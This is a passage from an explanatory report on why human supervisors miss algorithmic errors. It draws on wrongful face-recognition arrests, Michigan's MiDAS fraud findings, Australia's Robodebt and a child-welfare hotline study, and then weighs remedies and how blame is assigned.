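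Other parts of the story remain allegations. In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. In her complaint, she alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the physical description of the woman on camera, but went ahead anyway. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the match came from the fake ID, and that the department had no policy or training on face recognition. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police also had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA. Zibolski said he had found no sign of malicious or intentional conduct and described the case mainly as a training problem. The city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

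Zibolski issued a temporary directive in March 2026, before he retired. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the directive's five requirements. Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, a unit commander must approve each case first and track every submission, and detectives must use state or federal services instead of another department's software. These rules would probably have prevented this mix-up, because Fargo would have had to submit its own photos. But none of the five requires evidence beyond the match before an arrest. According to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, other people came to Fargo's attention when it did submit the surveillance photos. Each of them could be another look-alike.

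### How often this happens

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because it includes only cases that became public, and there is no national total of searches or correct arrests.

The known cases resemble one another, though. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, lives more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man allegedly tried to lure a child. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the software listed him as a possible match to grainy footage, and that the officer treated the list as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favor out of his warrant application. As in the Osorio and Lipps cases, the accused says basic detective work would have cleared him.

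Clearing the person doesn't always undo the harm. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, called "Nick", whose false arrest in Jacksonville cost him $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report about it survived.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

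Detectives had to apply for a warrant, but software that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013 let the agency accuse people of fraud and punish them without any employee looking at the case.

According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two differed. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, or gave an answer that its rules treated as suspicious, MiDAS classified the case as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

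Some of the discrepancies were not real. MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across all the weeks in the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might appear to have hidden wages.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. It announced the first results in 2016 and a larger count in 2017.

| Review | How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
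|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fully automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| 2017 | Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| 2017 | Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The fairer comparison is 85% against 44%, because both figures come from the 2017 review, which covers both types of finding. The 93% that people often compare with the 44% comes from a different review. On the 2017 figures, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong, meaning that the agency could not support the accusation of fraud. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

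We can't tell from these figures whether employees cut the error rate in half or caught no mistakes at all. If staff received the same mix of cases as the software decided alone, 85 of every 100 people accused were innocent. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% without letting any guilty person go, staff would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people, or 86%. But the agency didn't assign cases at random. If staff mostly handled cases with stronger evidence, only 44% of the suspects they received might have been innocent, and staff could have confirmed every accusation.

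"Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a few seconds of processing to a thorough investigation. The reviews cover only people the agency accused, so they omit anyone an employee cleared. To measure the value of the human check, the agency would have needed to process similar cases with and without it and keep records of the accusations that staff rejected.

Of the people accused with some human involvement, 44% should not have been. That rate is very high even without a comparison, and it suggests that the agency could not have solved the problem just by adding an employee to each case. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had taken.

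### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale, against the advice of people who understood the mistake. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes how this happened.

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two seemed inconsistent, a department employee usually investigated and, if necessary, asked the person's employer for pay records. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015 and moved online in 2016, the department largely dropped this step. It asked the person to explain the difference and, if it received no satisfactory answer, divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the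 person's income for each fortnight.

For example, a casual worker might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rule, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. If the government applies this rule to her average income, it will conclude that it overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and bill her for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

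She could challenge the bill with payslips, but the department sometimes asked for them years later, when the employer might have closed. A department employee with legal powers to demand evidence used to do the work of finding it, but the new procedure left that work to someone who might be ill, poor or unaware of the letter.

Unlike the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation software, this error was visible in a single file. Anyone with the fortnightly payslips could see the average was wrong, and several people said so. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, raised her concerns with managers and, in early 2017, with the head of the department. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that the department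 could not base a debt on averaging alone. An appeal would have produced a more authoritative ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people.

Taylor had noticed and understood the error, and she could report it, but she had no power to change how the department calculated debts. Successful appeals also left the method in place, since each canceled only one person's debt. If a hundred people received the same kind of false bill and five appealed successfully, the other 95 would still have to pay.

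The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In approving a class-action settlement in 2021, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", also heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

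Robodebt removed staff from individual cases, but senior officials still had the authority to stop the scheme. Some of them were warned about the error and let it continue, so missing supervision was only part of the failure.

### The school in Minab

Much less is certain about the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,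 Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on this target, because many people can work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before the war. If the intelligence was outdated, the error was bad input data, like the paid-off loan in Pell's file, and even a flawless algorithm could have passed it on. Only an official account is likely to settle whether anyone compared the target with recent images and what happened to the reported warnings.

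### Where each case failed

The table classifies each case by the earliest failure that the evidence supports. Two cases fit none of the three points of failure, because in one the agency had no supervisor and in the other people with authority had heard about the error.

| Case | Earliest point of failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Osorio | The detective did not notice that the match was wrong | Alleged in a lawsuit that a judge has allowed to proceed |
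| Lipps | Detectives did not notice that the search had used only the fake ID | Admitted by the police chief |
| MiDAS, fully automated findings | No supervisor | The agency's own reviews and a court's description |
| MiDAS, findings with human involvement | Unknown | The reviews give an error rate but not what staff saw or did |
| Robodebt, front-line staff | They understood the error but could not stop it | Royal Commission, based on staff evidence |
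| Robodebt, senior officials | They had warnings and authority but let the scheme continue | Royal Commission, though officials differed in what they knew |
| Minab | Not yet possible to classify | Press reports, with no official findings |

The entry for Lipps could change if Heck knew that she did not look like the woman on camera, as her lawsuit alleges. He would then have noticed a problem and either misunderstood or ignored it, and a better search procedure would do little to prevent that. Minab would be a failure to notice if nobody questioned outdated intelligence. If a warning reached a commander in time, that would point to a failure to act.

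## What helps a supervisor catch an algorithm's mistake?

Most of the supervisors in the cases so far let the error through, but staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and a fault made some scores wrong. The staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, though they apparently didn't know about the fault.

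### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate a family. The worker hears the caller's account and can search county records, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. The software condenses those records into a score that reflects how likely the county is to later take a child from the home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen labeled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a manager's approval to decline it.

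The main fault was that database queries sometimes returned a zero when the records contained something. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores in the 11,802 reports they analyzed were right or nearly right, but when they were wrong, the workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

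Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. The investigations' results suggest that the workers chose well. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigations of reports with too low a score led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

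The workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than at overriding wrong mandatory labels. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of mandatory labels overall, which gives a d′ of about 0.24. The true figure is somewhat higher because the 34% includes the wrong labels. For scores that were too low, d′ was about 0.8 if we count an investigation as a correction. One likely reason for the difference is that a caller's description of the danger can alert a worker to a score that is too low.

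These figures don't show whether workers recognized particular scores as wrong. Workers may have just weighed the call and the records for themselves, in which case their judgments would match a score calculated from the correct records more often. The families benefited either way, but the software still had the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped workers catch the software's mistakes. The workers could see the records that the software had misread. They had decided cases without a score before August 2016, so they knew how to interpret those records. They were also free to disagree, although a mandatory label made disagreeing take more effort. The study can't separate the effects of these features because nobody varied them. It also doesn't show whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well, since they would have less practice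 judging cases without a score.

Admissions officers at a selective American university had similar advantages. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications, using two models of about equal accuracy that gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the essays and recommendation letters. Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error includes an increase of one point, which would mean a quarter more admissions, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. Officers who ignored the scores completely would produce the same result, so the experiment is evidence that the officers judged independently,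 but not that they were good at finding errors.

Discretion can also do harm. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky where judges set harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Explanations

It seems reasonable to expect that supervisors who can see how an algorithm reached its output will see where it went wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same answers from the model, but only some participants saw its formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. It badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $700,000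 for the two extra bathrooms alone.

All participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, but in the first experiment, those who also saw the algorithm's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the national level, had the same result. The researchers suspected that reading the formula overloaded people with information, so they missed the odd layout.

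In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model's price more than participants who saw no warning, and seeing the model's formula no longer made a significant difference. The warning was unusually good, though, because the researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice, told participants exactly what to look at, and never put the warning on an ordinary apartment. The experiment didn't test how people would react after many needless warnings. The participants were also online workers, not professional appraisers.

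Explanations seem to help most when they make the algorithm's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Unlike a chart of forty weighted variables, a list of the debts behind Pell's score would probably meet that condition, because her officer could compare it with her bank statements in a minute.

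People who can't check an explanation may still find it persuasive. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was right, the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13%. But a persuasive explanation also made laypeople more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

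The hotline software gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had shown its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

### Training

There is less evidence for training than its popularity suggests. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, describes one training program in which people learned by watching others. The program reduced their cognitive biases and led them to take more advice. Taking more advice would help a radiologist who ignores a good AI, but it could make an overly trusting loan officer's decisions worse.

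Practice doesn't reliably teach people to reject an algorithm's bad advice. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Rehearsing a specific failure is more promising, though it only works for failures that someone has anticipated. For example, 737 MAX pilots now have to practice handling a runaway stabilizer in a simulator.

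*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who supervised AI agents, suggests teaching supervisors a more general skill, which is to identify the evidence that would expose a mistake. The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. Pell's officer could similarly reread the score several times and learn nothing, so useful training would start with which document could prove the score wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether such training works in a bank.

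### Deciding before seeing the output

Supervisors who form their own view first have something to compare with the algorithm's answer. In the third apartment experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before learning there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. This suggests that judging first removed the harm from seeing the formula. But everyone in that experiment judged first, so the evidence comes from comparing it with the earlier experiments.

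In an early trial version of the experiment, participants gave an estimate for one apartment, saw the model's answer and then moved on to the next apartment. Those who had seen the simplest formula began to give first estimates close to the model's answers before seeing them. After years of using the same software, a loan officer's supposedly independent first judgment might likewise come mostly from the software.

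Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that making people commit to a judgment first, or temporarily withholding information, reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three such techniques failed among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a related technique failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a trial with medical students, and judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues.

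People can also abandon a correct first answer. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists in China made an initial diagnosis, then saw an AI's assessment of the patient's voice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% overall but fell when the AI was wrong. The specialists were not clearly more likely to adopt its correct recommendations than its incorrect ones. Since no group saw the AI's assessment first, it's unclear from this study whether making an initial diagnosis limited the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

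Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's answer also takes away much of the time the algorithm saves. An officer with forty files to close can't assess each one from scratch. A manager could instead require officers to judge first on a random sample of files, which would at least show how often the software leads them to change a correct judgment to a wrong one.

### Confidence scores and hidden predictions

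Software that displays its confidence can direct a supervisor's attention to doubtful cases. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the software is right about 80% of the time when it displays 80% confidence. Even good calibration would not help Pell, because the model had no information showing that she had paid off the car loan, so its confidence would not reflect the mistake.

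Supervisors also have to use an algorithm's likelihood ratings sensibly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure in cases based on real hospital records. The clinicians saw an AI's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely each of three causes was. Wrong ratings still reduced their accuracy from 62% to 50%.

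The study mainly tested a different remedy: hiding the AI's doubtful predictions. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For one group, the software hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the software hid its prediction or would have hidden it.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Patients treated for a condition they did not have | Patients left untreated for a condition they had |
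|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. In the eye-tracking experiment, mammogram readers may have made the same mistake when the AI drew no outline around a tumor.

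Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. But the clinicians with prior experience were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Since the cases without AI always came first, fatigue may also have affected the comparison.

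In practice, the results could be worse, because the researchers knew the right answers and could hide every wrong prediction, while real software has to guess which predictions are wrong. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* describes a system that withholds estimates for heart scans it is likely to misread. This improved the average accuracy of the remaining estimates, but we can't tell from this how cardiologists would handle the scans that have no estimate.

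### Flagging doubtful loans

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, discuss a compromise called selective friction. The supervisor always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones for closer review. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain (p is 0% or 100%) and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. The lender chooses a limit and flags every prediction whose entropy is above it.

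This measure suits a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay. It would work badly for Pell's lender, which requires a chance of more than 90%. A limit of 0.8 would flag applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is between about 24% and 76%, nearly all of whom the lender should refuse anyway. It would not flag an applicant at 89% or 91%, where a small error changes the decision. Pell's lender should flag estimates close to its cut-off.

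Well-placed flags help a supervisor by directing her to files that are more likely to contain errors. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions, which left 605 wrong decisions when she reviewed all 10,000. If the lender flags 1,000 files that contain 180 of the 300 errors, and she reviews only those with the same skill and caution, she corrects 108 errors and makes 41 wrong overrides, leaving 233 wrong decisions. If the flags were no better than random, the 1,000 files would contain only about 30 errors, and she would leave about 330 wrong decisions, more than the 300 that would remain if she reviewed nothing.

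The outcome also depends on how the officer responds to the flag. Sargeant and colleagues distinguish four possibilities.

| Uncertain prediction | Officer's response | Result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of default | Agrees | Refusal | The officer ignores the flag and passes on the model's error or bias |
| Low risk of default | Overrides | Refusal | The officer's prejudice, or fear of the flag, costs a good applicant the loan |
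| Low risk of default | Agrees | Approval | The officer misses a real risk, and the borrower defaults |
| High risk of default | Overrides | Approval | The officer may be guessing, although this can also rescue a good applicant |

The most troubling case is when the officer refuses a low-risk applicant, because the model would have approved the loan and the human check causes the discrimination. The officer may have a sound reason to refuse, such as a document the model did not use, but a prejudiced officer can also use a flag as a respectable excuse.

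Discrimination can arise even if officers treat everyone alike. Suppose the model would approve 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 other applicants, but flags 200 of the immigrants and only 100 of the others because immigrants tend to have shorter credit histories. If officers refuse 20% of the flagged applicants in each group, they will turn away 40 immigrants and 20 others. If they are more suspicious of immigrants and refuse 30% of those flagged, they will turn away 60 immigrants. To catch this, a fair-lending team would have to compare officers' overrides across the two groups, as well as the model's predictions.

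Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags to hidden predictions mainly for legal reasons, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether flags improve lending decisions. They cite evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than chance or favor people who are already advantaged. However, that evidence seems to come from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail judges, so we can learn little from it about how often loan officers override badly.

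### Measures above the individual case

These remedies are all meant to help someone reviewing a single case. The framework by Gaube and colleagues also covers the people who watch the whole system and those who enforce the rules. At each level, someone has to monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Organizations can use the framework's template to record who does this, what information they get, how often they check and what they are authorized to change.

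Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. Filling in the template can therefore reveal a gap in oversight, but the researchers did not test whether organizations that use it catch more errors.

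Supervisors themselves also ask for clearly defined roles. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, where the AI tended to fail and what their colleagues thought. The study did not measure whether knowing these things would help them find more errors.

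A manager can measure how often a supervisor catches errors by planting some with known answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar test of an AI's scientific judgment, in which testers establish the correct answer independently, add one known error, and compare the AI's performance with and without an explicit instruction to audit. The same comparison would be useful for supervisors, because people who know about a test may try harder than usual. If a supervisor catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, but planting 100 errors at two a week would take about a year.

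The test also needs correct outputs, or people who distrust everything will score well. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% on an art task and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct.

Planting errors might also make supervisors more alert by making errors seem less rare. Suppose the reviewer from the lending example sets the best threshold for overriding the algorithm given the error rate she sees, and planted errors raise that rate from 3% to 8%. Her hit rate on real errors would rise from 19% to about 37%, and her false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 1.3%. In 10,000 decisions, she would catch about 53 more real errors but make 97 more wrong overrides. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least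 nearly twice as harmful as a wrong override. Experiments support using planted errors to measure performance, but their benefit to alertness is only a theoretical prediction.

**Logs of overrides and outcomes** are a well-supported way to find out what went wrong, but they prevent harm only if somebody reads them. A useful log records the output the supervisor saw, the inputs, the supervisor's decision and the outcome. The hotline study was possible because the county had kept the scores its workers saw, which De-Arteaga and colleagues could not have reconstructed afterwards, even with the correct data. The Dutch probation service can't say whether its faulty scores changed anyone's sentence, partly because nobody can reconstruct how staff used them.

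**Drift monitoring.** Algorithms can become less accurate as the population or the equipment changes, and individual users may not notice, as in the heart-sound experiment. Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. A technician who compared twenty outputs with verified diagnoses would expect 18 to be right at the original accuracy, give or take one or two, so a result of 12 would be a clear warning. This check requires prompt and reliable answers. A hospital can often get them from a follow-up scan, while a lender may wait years to learn who repays.

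Somebody who discovers a widespread fault needs **the authority to suspend the system**. In the diagnostic example by Gaube and colleagues, a senior clinician suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The organization also needs another way to do the work. The Dutch probation service kept using its faulty tool for months because it had no replacement ready. Suspension can also be automatic. On the redesigned 737 MAX, MCAS switches itself off if the two vanes disagree. No study has compared organizations with and without the power to suspend a system, so the evidence for it comes from what happened in cases where it was missing.

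**Recourse.** An affected person may know facts that no supervisor can see, such as that they paid off a loan or have never visited Maryland. Huang and Grote propose letting people check their data and then rerunning the algorithm, which would require someone who can examine the evidence in a dispute. The result should also go to whoever maintains the software, because successful Robodebt appeals canceled individual debts but left the income averaging in place. This is still only a recommendation, and there is little evidence on which kind of appeal corrects the most errors. Complaints also wouldn't reveal errors in a person's favor.

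The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes testing a high-risk system together with its human oversight in a randomized trial before an organization may use it. If the oversight can't prevent the system's biases, the organization should not use the system in that form. A trial would be expensive, but it could show whether remedies that look sensible separately work together in an actual office.

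### Which remedy for which failure

| Remedy | Point of failure it addresses | Evidence that it reduces mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information, experience and freedom to override | All three | Fairly good: a large field study, but nobody varied the features separately |
| Explanations | Understanding | Mixed: they help when easy to check and can otherwise increase trust in errors |
| Training | Noticing and understanding | Weak: few direct tests of catching errors |
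| Deciding first | Noticing | Mixed: several failures in medical settings |
| Confidence scores | Noticing | Weak: wrong scores still misled clinicians |
| Hiding doubtful predictions | Noticing | One randomized experiment: less overtreatment, but no fewer missed treatments than with wrong AI |
| Warning about a specific oddity | Noticing | Good in one large experiment with laypeople |
| Selective friction | Noticing | Untested in lending, with a risk of discriminatory overrides |
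| Planted errors and logs | Noticing, and finding out which step failed | Good for measurement, little tested as prevention |
| Drift monitoring | Noticing patterns across cases | Sound in theory if correct answers are available |
| Power to suspend | Acting | Recommended on the basis of past cases |
| Recourse | Any, usually after the decision | Recommended, little tested |

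## Who is responsible when the supervisor misses the error?

A supervisory failure usually involves a developer who built the software, an organization that chose to use it, and a supervisor who missed the error. Pell's case also involves the credit bureau that kept an outdated file. The supervisor is the easiest to identify and often the first to be blamed, but European law places nearly all its duties on the organizations.

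### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame, despite having had little control over the failure.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks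 to avoid shutting down the reactor.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the same pattern. The safety driver was streaming a television show, but Uber's software had also failed to recognize the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

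Formal rules, like headlines, can put the blame on the human supervisor. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Elish notes that this wording has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over more of the flying. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has not officially malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

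Elish doesn't claim that this happens to every operator. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign of the error was patients' reports of pain. Investigators had studied the cause for months before the accidents became widely known, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Long investigations also moved much of the blame for the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing, although people still dispute the pilots' responsibility. Operators seem most likely to be blamed soon after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has examined the design.

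Her article is about press coverage and public opinion, mainly in the United States. It doesn't examine who ends up paying damages or settle when a supervisor deserves blame.

### When is it fair to blame the supervisor?

The best reply to Elish is that checking is the supervisor's job. A pharmacist who agrees to verify prescriptions can't excuse a missed overdose by saying the computer approved it, because the patient was relying on the pharmacist to catch such mistakes. If bad design were always an excuse, supervisors would have little reason to check. We can also blame the supervisor without excusing the designer, since Uber and its driver can both have acted badly.

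The argument for blaming the supervisor is convincing when the supervisor could have caught the error. A detective who has days to find out where a suspect was, and doesn't try, can't reasonably blame the face-recognition software. The argument is much less convincing for a pilot who has seconds to diagnose a fault that the manual doesn't mention. If we apply the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility, blame is fair only if the supervisor knew that such errors occur, could get the evidence, had enough time to examine it in every case, and had the power to act on it without being punished.

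Pell's officer had forty files to close, which allows twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Comparing Pell's debts with her bank statements would take about a minute, so lack of time is a poor excuse unless the officer had many other duties. Lack of knowledge may be a better one, because the lender may never have mentioned that bureau files go out of date. The officer would deserve a good part of the blame if the lender had said to compare every debt with the statements. If the lender had assigned 400 files, leaving 72 seconds for each, it would deserve most of the blame.

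A single missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. A conscientious supervisor who catches 60% of errors misses the other 40%. If the errors are independent and equally hard to spot, she would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time. An employer who sees that happen has good reason to investigate, but the errors may have been impossible to detect from the files she was given.

Supervisors who realize they can't do the job should also tell somebody. Colleen Taylor did so at Robodebt, and it would be unfair to blame her for the false debts that followed. An officer who silently confirms 400 refusals a day for years is harder to excuse, but the manager who set the quota is more to blame, because the manager could change it without risking a job.

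Who deserves blame is a separate question from who should pay. Pell loses her deposit whether the officer was lazy or exhausted, and the lender could compensate her without finding out which. In Britain and the United States, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a victim doesn't usually have to rely on what the employee can afford. But the victim must first have a legal claim, which is often harder to establish than the employer's responsibility for the employee.

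### Green's case against relying on supervisors

If many supervisors lack the knowledge, time or power to do their job, a law that requires supervision may do little good. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such laws can even do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world and found three approaches:

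- Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated.
- Fourteen emphasize that officials must keep their discretion.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green thinks all three fail. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials in courts and welfare offices usually have discretion already, and most of the evidence he reviews suggests that they override algorithms badly. The documents that require meaningful involvement don't define it. They mostly require that people have the authority to override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information, but he finds little evidence that people can meet these requirements or that meeting them improves decisions. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often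 as they actually were.

His second criticism is that a human check makes a bad tool look safe and gives its owner someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". According to Green, he had himself admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected to it. Changing the description in this way lets an organization credit the software for good results while blaming its staff for mistakes.

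Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS scores. The court approved the use of the score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score that changes no sentences can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, including face recognition by police, however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide routine matters by itself. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In cases between these, people should decide without the algorithm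 unless tests show that it helps them. The agency would run these tests first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the software, and keep monitoring the staff afterwards.

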